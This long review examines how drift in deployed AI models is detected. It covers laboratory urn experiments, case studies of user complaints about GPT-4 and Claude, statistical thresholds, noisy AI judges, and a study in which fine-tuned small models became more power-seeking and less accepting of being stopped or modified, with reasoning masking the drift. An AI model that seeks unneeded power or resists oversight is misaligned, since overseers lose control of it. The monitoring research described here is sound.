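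Li and colleagues suggest better record-keeping, a waiting period before acting on a signal, and feedback that covers several cases at once. They point out that the feedback in their study was immediate and clear, while feedback outside the laboratory is often late and ambiguous.

Telling people to think more abstractly may not solve the problem. *Detecting regime shifts* (Kirshner, 2023) reports an experiment in which an abstract mindset reduced overreaction in stable, noisy settings but worsened underreaction in unstable, precise ones. A general instruction to stay calm could likewise reduce false alarms but delay the response to real changes.

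### Where people came close to the right answer

In some conditions people did quite well. Li and colleagues' students earned almost as much as a Bayesian in two systems with a transition probability of 2%, one with the lowest diagnosticity and the other with the highest. Massey and Wu's review of older research also mentions a 1968 experiment by Chinnis and Peterson in which some behavior was approximately optimal, although they still found their subjects not sensitive enough to the quality of the data.

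The weights were also nearly correct in the middle of the range, where people treated a transition probability of 5%, for example, as 5.2% or 5.8%. This is weak evidence of skill, because a person who reacted in much the same way to every system would be about right for one of them.

The good earnings in the noisy system with a 2% transition probability are more surprising, because students overreacted strongly there. They probably lost little because the switch never happens in about four out of five such series, and the payment formula deducts little for answers that are somewhat too high. Kremer and colleagues, by contrast, found that biased judgment hurt forecasters more in stable settings than in unstable ones. The harm from overreaction thus depends on how the estimate is used. An estimate ten points too high does no harm if a monitor only writes it down, but it could be expensive if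 it leads a company to withdraw a working model.

### From urns to chatbots

None of these experiments used an AI system. How their results apply to monitoring depends on which kind of urn a deployed model resembles, and that depends on what the monitor looks at.

In the running example, where bad replies rise from 5% to 8%, D in Lorden's formula is 0.0081 for one reply and 1.62 for a day's sample of 200 replies. It is 0.081 for a ball from the noisiest urns and 1.76 for a ball from the most precise urns. One reply is therefore a tenth as informative as a ball from the noisiest urns, and a day's sample is almost as informative as a ball from the most precise urns.

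Changes may also be much rarer than in the experiments. Chauvin and colleagues found suspected changes at commercial endpoints at an average rate that works out to about 0.24% a day. At that rate, someone who reads a few conversations each day is in an extremely stable and noisy setting, where system neglect predicts the most overreaction.

For a person who sees daily counts, changes are rare and the evidence is fairly precise, and one part of the bias raises the estimated probability of a change while the other lowers it. Suppose that 16 of the 200 replies are bad on the first day of monitoring. With a transition probability of 0.24%, the probability of a change should be about 1%. Wang and colleagues' subjects treated a transition probability of 1% as if it were 3.7%. A monitor who also used 3.7%, in place of 0.24%, would put the probability of a change at 16%. If the monitor also gave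 the count as little weight as those subjects gave to the most diagnostic balls, the estimate would fall to 9%, which is still far too high. These figures are only an illustration, because they extend the laboratory results to a rarer kind of change than anyone in these experiments faced.

There is still some reason to prefer counts. The students in Li and colleagues' study did well in the stable, precise system, and they clearly learned from feedback only in precise systems.

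Counts also include the good replies. A bad reply in the example has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which makes it about as strong evidence as a blue ball from the noisiest urns. The ten bad replies on a normal day together multiply the odds of drift by 110, but the 190 good replies more than cancel this out, so the whole day reduces the odds to about a quarter of what they were. Anyone who remembers only the bad replies will find evidence of drift almost every day. Subjects in the urn experiments did not face this problem because they saw red balls as clearly as blue ones.

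A deployed model's behavior is also much more likely to change when its provider announces an update than on an ordinary day. If people adjust too little for this, they will be relatively slow to accept signs of drift just after an update and relatively quick to see drift in the months between updates. Massey and Wu advise organizations to work harder to find out how stable their environment is and how reliable its signals are. For a deployed model, a log of known changes would help with judging stability, and null tests with judging reliability.

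Real monitors have to estimate the parameters themselves because nobody shows them the values. Massey and Wu's subjects neglected parameters they could see throughout the experiment, and people seem unlikely to allow for them better when they have to estimate them. Comparing people with a perfect reasoner also becomes less clear, because two sensible people could start with different estimates of how often a provider changes its model. A judgment that looks like an overreaction may come from someone who believes that silent updates are common.

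Monitors may also want a particular answer. Massey and Wu suggest that people who benefit from the old regime will be slower to accept that it has ended. A team that has spent months on an update might similarly be slow to accept that the update made the model worse, while a customer who dislikes the provider might be quick to believe it. Participants in the urn experiments earned money only for accuracy, so the experiments cannot show how strong this effect is.

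People have an advantage with text that they did not have with the urns. Every blue ball in a series is equally strong evidence of a change, but some replies are much stronger evidence than others. If a chatbot that has always answered in English replies to an English question in Chinese, that single reply may be better evidence of a change than a day's count of bad replies. A person who knows the system well may recognize such a reply at once. The experiments do not test this ability, which is the one that advocates of human monitors rely on most.

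Monitors can also ask for more data, while the subjects had to answer after each ball and wait for the next. A monitor who suspects a change can send the same prompt 50 times and compare the replies with a baseline, which makes a noisy setting more precise. If monitors always run such a test before acting on a suspicion, an overreaction costs only a few dollars and takes some time. Underreaction is then the more serious mistake, because a monitor who suspects nothing will not run the test.

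The urn method could be adapted to test how far the laboratory pattern holds for chatbots. Participants would read a series of conversations with a chatbot, which in some series switches to an altered version partway through. After each conversation, they would state the probability that a switch had occurred. The experimenters would vary how often switches happen and how different the two versions are. They could then calculate the correct probability for someone who only counts a particular behavior, such as flattery, and test whether participants who read the full text do better or worse.

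## User complaints against measurements: GPT-4 in 2023, Claude in 2025 and 2026

Unlike subjects in the urn experiments, who learned after each series whether the process had changed, people who complain that a chatbot has become worse rarely find out whether it has. The provider may not answer, and sometimes doesn't know either. In a few cases, researchers took measurements or the provider traced the cause, so the users' complaints can be checked.

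### GPT-4 in 2023

By July 2023, many enthusiasts had been convinced for about two months that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was getting worse. Some believed that OpenAI had degraded it to cut computing costs, which the company denied. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that people were noticing more of the model's flaws now that the novelty had worn off.

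That month, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered through its API. The table gives some of the results, including later revisions.

| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
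| The same code with the formatting removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering opinion questions | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| Answering questions that it should refuse | 21% answered | 5% answered |
| Looking up facts in several steps | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |

The larger differences are well beyond noise. When Chen and colleagues put the opinion questions to the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, at most 7% of the answers differed, compared with 27% between the two versions. Kaplan describes these repeat runs as the closest published counterpart to a null test, although they covered only one task.

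Many readers took the paper as proof that the complaints were justified. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the paper showed a change in behavior, not in capability. A capability is something a model can do with the right prompt, while behavior is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities in an initial training run, which takes months and which developers don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability.

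Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence concerned the prime test. In the paper's first version, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored perfectly. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

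Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and the table shows the results. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the June version, which classified about 99% of the numbers as composite. It therefore got nearly all the composites right but only 2.4% of the primes.

The March version was not just guessing, however. To score 84% on a balanced test, it must have recognized at least 68% of the composites, even if it got every prime right. The two tests probably gave different results because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, which about 95% of the composites in the range have. In March, GPT-4 could work out that 9,175 is divisible by 5, but in June it usually ignored the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%.

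The result for code depended even more on the scoring. In the original scoring, the March version solved 26 of the 50 problems and the June version solved five, a fall too large to be chance. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which would make the code display neatly in a chat window but stopped it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved 35 problems, nine more than the March version, a difference that could be chance.

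This was behavioral drift, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that it could break a product built on the model. But it didn't prove the users right, because they had complained about quality in general, while some of the measured tasks improved and others got worse. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall. Many of the complaints also probably predated the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Matei Zaharia, another author, confirmed that the paper did not suggest the cost cutting that some had suspected.

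### Claude in August and September 2025

Two years later, users of Claude made similar complaints, and they were right. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), reports of worse replies began in early August, but the company at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the systems that run its models.

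One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the bug from August 5 to September 4 and describes the affected share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests as small until August 29. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routine load-balancing change that day sent more short requests to servers meant for inputs of up to a million tokens. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

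The second bug was a configuration error that put odd characters or broken code into replies. The third was a fault in the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips, and it sometimes made the model drop the most probable next token. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the main fixes to September 2–12.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may miss it. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis because engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

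Averaging is another likely reason. Suppose that 1% of requests go to the wrong server and that each of them is 20 percentage points more likely to get a bad reply. The overall rate of bad replies rises by 0.2 points, or by 3.2 points in an hour when 16% of requests are misrouted. Few evaluations could detect a 0.2-point rise, but a user whose requests keep going to the wrong server experiences the full 20-point increase.

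The same arithmetic explains why careful users could disagree. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) points to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms, where a fault on one may not affect the others. On Google's cloud service, the routing bug affected fewer than one request in 250,000, so customers there who saw nothing wrong were also correct.

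Users noticed the routing bug within days, but Anthropic took about a month to remove it. By comparison, OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. That fault affected everyone at once and had an obvious symptom, and OpenAI knew which update to suspect.

Users were less successful at guessing the cause. A common theory was that Anthropic served a weaker model when demand was high. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that bugs alone caused the problems. Outsiders can't verify this, but bugs that affected different models on different dates fit the pattern of complaints at least as well as a deliberate policy.

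### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next wave of complaints concerned Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read, edit and test a programmer's files with little supervision. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness.

| Start | Change | Effect | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | April 7 | 34 days |
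| March 26 | Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour's break | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, making the model forgetful and repetitive | April 10 | 15 days |
| April 16 | An instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 at the end | Worse code | April 20 | 4 days |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but again had trouble distinguishing the reports from ordinary variation. At first, neither its employees' use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problem.

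Each change went unnoticed for a different reason. Anthropic had measured the effect of lower effort beforehand and accepted slightly less intelligence for much shorter waits. It announced the change in a dialog box, but some users missed it, and one developer reported losing about a day's work before finding out. Users mainly complained that Anthropic had made the wrong tradeoff, and no test of the model could have settled whether they were right.

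The deletion bug passed several human and automated code reviews. It occurred only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. The company took over a week to find the cause after it started looking. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the faulty code along with the surrounding code, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

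The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The more evaluations a company runs, the more likely it is that one will show a drop by chance, and Anthropic does not give the number it ran or the margin of error. Chance is less likely here, though, because the drop was the same in both models.

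Willison (2026), who had doubted the complaints about GPT-4, concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints about Claude Code were grounded in real problems. Neither the underlying models nor the API had changed, so none of the endpoint tests described earlier would have raised an alarm if run only on the API.

### Issue 42796

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page, a complaint backed by far more data than usual. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that it drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. For the analysis behind it, described in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude itself examine a developer's own logs of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions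 such as reading or editing a file.

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Reversals such as "oh wait" per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |

benvanik attributed the decline to a cut in how much the model reasoned before acting. From early March, Claude Code had stopped recording the reasoning in users' logs. The analysis therefore estimated its length from a signature stored with each block of reasoning, which had tracked the length closely while both were visible. By this estimate, the median had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before the reasoning disappeared from the logs.

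Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, answered that the disappearance was only a display change and did not affect how much the model reasoned. For the earlier fall, Cherny pointed to the February 9 launch of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, and to the lower default effort in early March. Users could reverse both changes in their settings. The log's owner replied that the decline had continued with maximum effort and with adaptive thinking turned off.

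The logs are good evidence that something changed for this user, but they don't fit the faults that Anthropic later confirmed. The number of files read for each edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of the three harness changes. The launch of Opus 4.6 fits the timing better. Much of what the analysis measured may therefore have been a new model working differently, and reading fewer files is not always a fault.

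The baseline is also weak. Within the supposedly good period, the ratio fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the next, a larger proportional drop than the one between the good and bad periods. The ratio evidently depends heavily on the work being done. Based on the percentages in the analysis, the good period included only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the bad one. In early March, the user had also gone from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more. A person supervising more sessions may interrupt more often even if the model is the same.

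Some of the other figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. But benvanik had added each phrase after seeing the model use it, so the list was bound to match the later period better. The analysis also reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March, but February's count of 1,498 requests is almost certainly incomplete, since the user sent 5,608 prompts that month.

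After March 8, estimated reasoning was 17.7% shorter outside US business hours, contrary to the user's expectations and the common belief that Claude was worst during those hours. The analysis still concluded that reasoning depended on server load, because the hours now differed more than before. If shorter reasoning either during or outside business hours counts as support for that conclusion, the comparison can't test it. The hour with the longest average, 1 a.m., also had only 13 observations.

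Anthropic's first answer, which Cherny posted on April 6, was also incomplete. The deletion bug had been active for 11 days by then, and Anthropic did not fix it until April 10. Hours after Cherny's post, another user supplied identifiers for five sessions, and Cherny read the transcripts. All five had run at high effort, so the lower default did not explain the errors. Adaptive thinking had produced no reasoning on the turns where the model invented facts, such as an API version number, while the answers on turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the sessions saw no reliable change.

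Five transcripts revealed a plausible cause that an analysis of 234,760 tool calls had not isolated. The analysis showed that some averages had moved, but it couldn't separate the effects of the new model, the settings and the user's workload. The transcripts could link a mistake to a particular turn, without showing how common such mistakes were.

### The MarginLab tracker

The website MarginLab, which has no stake in the argument, runs the same 50 tasks through Claude Code every day. The tasks come from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems, and the pass rate is the share that Claude Code completes. MarginLab uses the ordinary Claude Code program, so it tests the harness as well as the model.

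Results from 50 tasks a day are very noisy. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change must reach 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant over one day's 50 runs, 4.8 points over 350 runs and 2.3 points over 1,400. These thresholds assume that the baseline is exact.

In late January 2026, the tracker flagged a statistically significant decline. The pass rate over the past month was 54% across 655 runs, compared with a baseline of 58%. If the true baseline was exactly 58%, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold for significance.

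The result is no longer statistically significant once the baseline's error is included. If MarginLab had measured the baseline with another 655 runs, chance would produce a difference of four points about 14% of the time. MarginLab would have needed more than 5,000 baseline runs to keep the result significant. At 50 runs a day, that would have taken over 100 days, but Opus 4.5 had been available for only about two months.

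Repeated testing weakens the result further. The tracker checks daily, weekly and monthly pass rates and reports a significant difference in any of them. If the three checks were independent, an unchanged system would have a 14% chance of triggering an alert on any given day. The real figure is lower because the periods overlap, but the chance of at least one false alert grows with each day of testing.

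The tracker's formula may overstate the noise, because it treats every run as an equally uncertain coin flip, and some tasks are so easy or so hard that the result hardly ever varies. Suppose the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day, and the tool always solves 40% of them, never solves 30%, and solves the rest 60% of the time. The average is still 58%, but the noise is only about half of what the formula gives. The January decline would then be significant even with an uncertain baseline. Publishing the results for each task would show whether they follow this pattern.

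Thariq, another member of the Claude Code team, said in an online discussion of the tracker that Anthropic had introduced a harness problem on January 26 and reversed it on January 28. The problem could have affected at most three daily runs, or 150 of the 655. To lower the monthly average by four points on its own, it would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by more than 17 points, to about 40%. A drop that large would probably have crossed the daily threshold on at least one of the three days, but the decline under discussion was in the monthly average. The problem may have contributed to that decline but is unlikely to explain all of it.

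In the same discussion, a co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Doing so five times a day would reduce the daily threshold to about 2.5 points, but it would require 30 times as many runs.

The tracker was also poorly suited to detecting that spring's faults. Benchmark tasks run from start to finish and are unlikely to sit idle for an hour, so they would hardly ever have triggered the deletion bug. The instruction about length lasted four days, long enough for about 200 runs. With that many runs the detection threshold is roughly seven points, and the measured drop was 3%. Anthropic also introduced the instruction together with Opus 4.7, so there was no earlier baseline for that model in Claude Code. Of the three changes, only the lower default effort lasted long enough and applied widely enough for such a tracker to have had a reasonable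 chance of detecting it.

In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports daily pass rates on the same benchmark that spring: about 54% with Opus 4.6, rising to 65% with Opus 4.7 and later falling to about 52%. A fall of 13 points is far beyond noise if it lasts even a week. The instruction about length is an unlikely cause, because Opus 4.7 had it from the start, and the pass rate should have risen when Anthropic removed it after four days. Tracking pass rates can establish a large decline without identifying its cause.

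### How often complaints are wrong

The false alarm rate of user complaints is unknown, and we can't estimate it from postmortems, because they cover the complaints that turned out to be right. A company that finds a bug may publish a postmortem, but one that investigates and finds nothing usually publishes nothing, and the complaints are soon forgotten. The confirmed cases can therefore make users look like better detectors than they are.

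Complaints about AI models are also so common that some will coincide with a real fault by luck. Brown writes that a discussion about Claude Code getting worse takes off every few weeks. A complaint made on a random day between August 5, 2025 and April 20, 2026 would have had almost a one in three chance of coinciding with at least one of the faults described above. The chance would be lower in a typical period, since this one begins and ends with a fault. Even so, a complaint that coincides with a fault is weak evidence that the user detected it.

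Users can also be convinced of a change that never happened. One participant in the MarginLab discussion asked whether a run of good luck might explain some of the disappointment. If a model fails seriously on 2% of prompts and each user sends 140 prompts in two weeks, about 6% of users will see no serious failures in that time, and about 6% will see six or more. Among a million users of an unchanged model, some 3,700 will have two weeks with no serious failures followed by two weeks with at least six. The model will seem much worse to these users, and they are the most likely to post about it.

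The complaints in that discussion also contradicted one another. One person recalled that everything had worked well over the holidays, when Anthropic doubled its usage limits. Another said that the results over the same holidays were so bad on some days that they switched to competitors' models. The accounts could differ because of different servers or tasks, luck, or people becoming more demanding as they use a model for harder work.

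When many people complain at once, their complaints are weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would be, because users read each other's posts. Someone who has just read that Claude has become lazy is more likely to notice a lazy reply and to blame an update for it. System neglect may then lead that person to read too much into the reply.

A provider could measure the false alarm rate with an A/B test in which users don't know which version they have, by counting how many in each group report a change. Reports from users who still had the old version would be false alarms. If 0.5% of them complained, compared with 0.6% of users with the update, the update would not have caused most of the complaints in the second group. The comparison would work even if public discussion had made everyone suspicious, because the suspicion would affect both groups. Anthropic has promised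 more gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence, which would make such a count possible.

Until someone publishes such figures, the content of a complaint is a better guide than the number of people who share it. Anthropic credited its fixes in 2026 to users who had sent feedback from within Claude Code or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. With a reproducible example, an engineer can run the same request on the old and new versions and compare the results. An engineer can't do that with a complaint like "Claude feels lazy this week", even when it is true. A reproducible example also lets the engineer read a conversation that privacy rules would otherwise protect.

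## How small a shift can be told from noise

A reproducible example proves that a fault exists, but not that it has become more common. To show an increase, a monitor needs counts from before and after the suspected change. The detectors described earlier all use such counts, so their practical value depends on how much evidence the counts contain.

### Rare behavior

The most serious misbehavior is usually rare, which makes changes in it hard to detect. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 0.4% of requests before an update and to 0.9% afterward. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, a company needs about

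n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

replies from each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The expression in square brackets comes to 0.0129, so n is 7.84 × 0.0129 / 0.005², or about 4,050. On average, the first sample would contain 16 dangerous answers and the second 36. A company that scores 200 replies a day would need almost three weeks of data from each version.

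Kaplan uses these two rates to show why many published reports of drift in open models are hard to interpret. The rates in those reports are often below 1%. Shifts in more common behaviors take far less data to detect. Detecting the running example's rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,050 replies from each version. Detecting a doubling takes about 430 if the behavior starts at 5%, but 23,500 if it starts at 0.1%.

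These figures assume that the scoring is perfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for what an imperfect AI judge reports:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the flagged rate in the example rises only from 1.36% to 1.80%. Almost three quarters of the flags before the update are mistakes. The company now needs about 12,300 replies from each version. A small change in the judge would also look like drift. If its specificity fell to 98.5% while the model stayed the same, the flagged rate would rise to 1.85%, slightly above the 1.80% that the real change produces.

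Some judges mostly make the opposite mistake and miss real failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a commercial product that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure and flagged nothing in one batch. A flagged rate near zero from such a judge is weak evidence about the true rate. In principle, the company could estimate the true rate by working backward through the formula, but that means dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and the correction becomes unstable when this number is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 99%, the number is 0.19, so any error in the flagged rate grows more than fivefold.

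A company can also test the model on harder questions. If the model misbehaves on 40% of them, detecting a rise to 50% takes fewer than 400 replies from each version. But misbehavior rates on hard questions may not change in step with rates in ordinary use, as OpenAI found when its simulated and live results for GPT-5.6 Sol conflicted.

### Null tests and known doses

A technician checks a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing an object of known mass. Kaplan's October 2026 study applies both checks to the measurement of drift. Kaplan had developed the method a month earlier, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), to measure how quantization and similar optimizations affect a model's answers.

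The drift study used three sets of prompts. The first tested whether a model would decline money, access or influence that its task did not require, and the second tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each had 30 questions in six paraphrases. The third set had 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Kaplan gave the prompts to two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, of which only Qwen can reason before it answers.

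At the usual 5% level, chance should produce about two false differences in Kaplan's 40 null tests. Kaplan found two on self-interest, one on oversight and none on harmful requests, so the stated margins of error were about right. But changing servers added more noise, with the unmodified Qwen's self-interest results varying by up to about three percentage points between servers. A monitor's null test should therefore cover the same range of servers and dates as its real comparisons.

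For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100%. The baseline was the version trained only on correct answers. This matters because even fine-tuning on correct answers has side effects. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice. If the baseline had been the original model, that drop would also have counted as an effect of the harmful answers.

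Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, which accounted for 73 to 96% of the variability in a comparison on self-interest, far more than the judge's inconsistency. The earlier study had found much the same. When Kaplan gave an unmodified model 40 hard problems twice, it solved nine of them on only one of the two attempts. Asking more questions would reduce this noise, but a better judge would not.

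The table gives the smallest drift that Kaplan's test would detect 80% of the time, in percentage points, for three comparisons.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful training against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% harmful training against the original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

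The test is most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning because that model gave the desired answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, which left little room for random variation. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions. The test for harmful requests is too coarse for most purposes, since it would have a good chance of missing a drop in the refusal rate from 87% to 75%.

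### One overall score

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behavior. In that run, the version of Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall than before, which was well within the noise. But its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16, although the oversight drop was only borderline significant.

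Averaging explains most of this. If two scores out of seven fall by 18 and 16 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by about five. The preliminary run could not reliably detect an overall change smaller than seven or eight points. Kaplan's earlier study shows the same problem with quantization. Storing Qwen's weights at 3-bit precision lowered its ratings by 0.7 points overall on a seven-point scale, but by 0.1 on simple arithmetic and 1.1 on hard problems.

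Scoring behaviors separately makes false alarms more likely. An unchanged model has a 30% chance of failing at least one of seven independent tests at the 5% level. To check for false alarms, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two behaviors that had moved and tested them again. The drift on self-interest was real, but it was 12 points instead of 18. Some shrinkage is normal, because a score that stands out in a first run is often partly due to chance.

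### Drift that reasoning masked

Switching Qwen's reasoning off produced the most surprising result. The table's two middle columns show the percentage-point change in how often Qwen gave the desired answer on self-interest, relative to the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
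| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

For the last column, Kaplan examined the numbers that Qwen computes while processing a prompt, and used published software to find a direction in them that separates power-seeking replies from others. The column lists how far each version had moved in that direction, as a percentage of the movement at 100% harmful training.

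With reasoning on, the answers showed no detectable drift until 90% of the training data were harmful. At 75%, Kaplan could rule out a drift of more than about three points. But with reasoning off, the same weights produced a drift of 30 points, and the internal reading had already moved most of the way. A narrow margin of error therefore applies only to the configuration tested.

With 75% harmful training data, a few sentences of reasoning (256 tokens) masked most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to five. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, the drift fell only from 23 points to 15, and this reduction may have been due to chance. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of Qwen's replies, so the aligned answers do not seem to have concealed a plan to give bad ones.

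Kaplan suggests that the training may mainly have changed how Qwen answers directly, since none of the training examples contained reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to influence its answers again. If the first explanation is right, fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning could produce drift both with and without reasoning. Kaplan did not test this, or whether larger models behave the same way.

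Internal readings can't replace behavioral tests, because they require access to the weights and also respond to harmless training. Training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making its answers more self-interested, and that shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful answers. Outsiders can learn much of what internal readings show by testing with reasoning off, if the provider allows it. A product with several reasoning levels, such as ChatGPT, needs a separate baseline for each level.

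### A collapse without a warning

A monitor that watches a single conversation lacks the clean baseline and the hundreds of replies from each version that Kaplan had. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), Şenol tested whether detectors could warn of failure in conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, a simulated user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer. Şenol ran 30 of these conversations with each of three models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

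The accuracy of all three models fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within the first twenty turns. Accuracy also collapsed in conversations that stayed easy, so harder questions were not the cause. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation history, their accuracy averaged 0.65 to 0.71 over the last 80 turns.

A deployed system usually has no answer key, so Şenol looked for warnings in measures that do not need one. Consistency is how often repeated samples give the same answer, coherence is how rarely the steps of an answer contradict each other, and stability is how similar the repeated samples are in wording. Şenol ran CUSUM and four other standard detectors on these measures and on accuracy, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of conversations whose difficulty did not change. None of the measures gave a reliable early warning across the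 models, for three reasons.

Accuracy fell from the first turn, so the decline began inside the reference period, when a detector has to learn what is normal. Accuracy also collapsed in the conversations of constant difficulty, which were supposed to define normal behavior. When detectors monitored accuracy, most settings had no threshold that met the 5% target. Detectors that monitored the other measures caught at most 11% of the changes in difficulty that Şenol had scheduled for later in the conversations.

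A single conversation also holds too little data to detect a small shift reliably. Şenol used the conversations with state summaries, which removed the early collapse, and tried to detect the scheduled changes, which moved accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3. CUSUM on accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence caught 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of 12 unchanged conversations for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma. For Llama, the rule was therefore only slightly more likely to raise an alarm when something had changed (61%) than when nothing had (50%).

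If a model is right 80% of the time, its accuracy over 20 turns has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Şenol calculates that accuracy must drop by at least 24 points for a single check of this average to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Pooling six conversations lowers the minimum to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to five. The minimum is higher for a detector that checks after every turn, because it has more chances to give a false alarm.

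The detector's design also hurt its performance, because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and the first scheduled change came at turn 34. A revised version without this delay caught 14 of 18 changes in Llama's accuracy but gave false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged conversations. When it tracked coherence instead of accuracy, it caught only 5 of 18 changes for Llama and 8 of 18 for Gemma.

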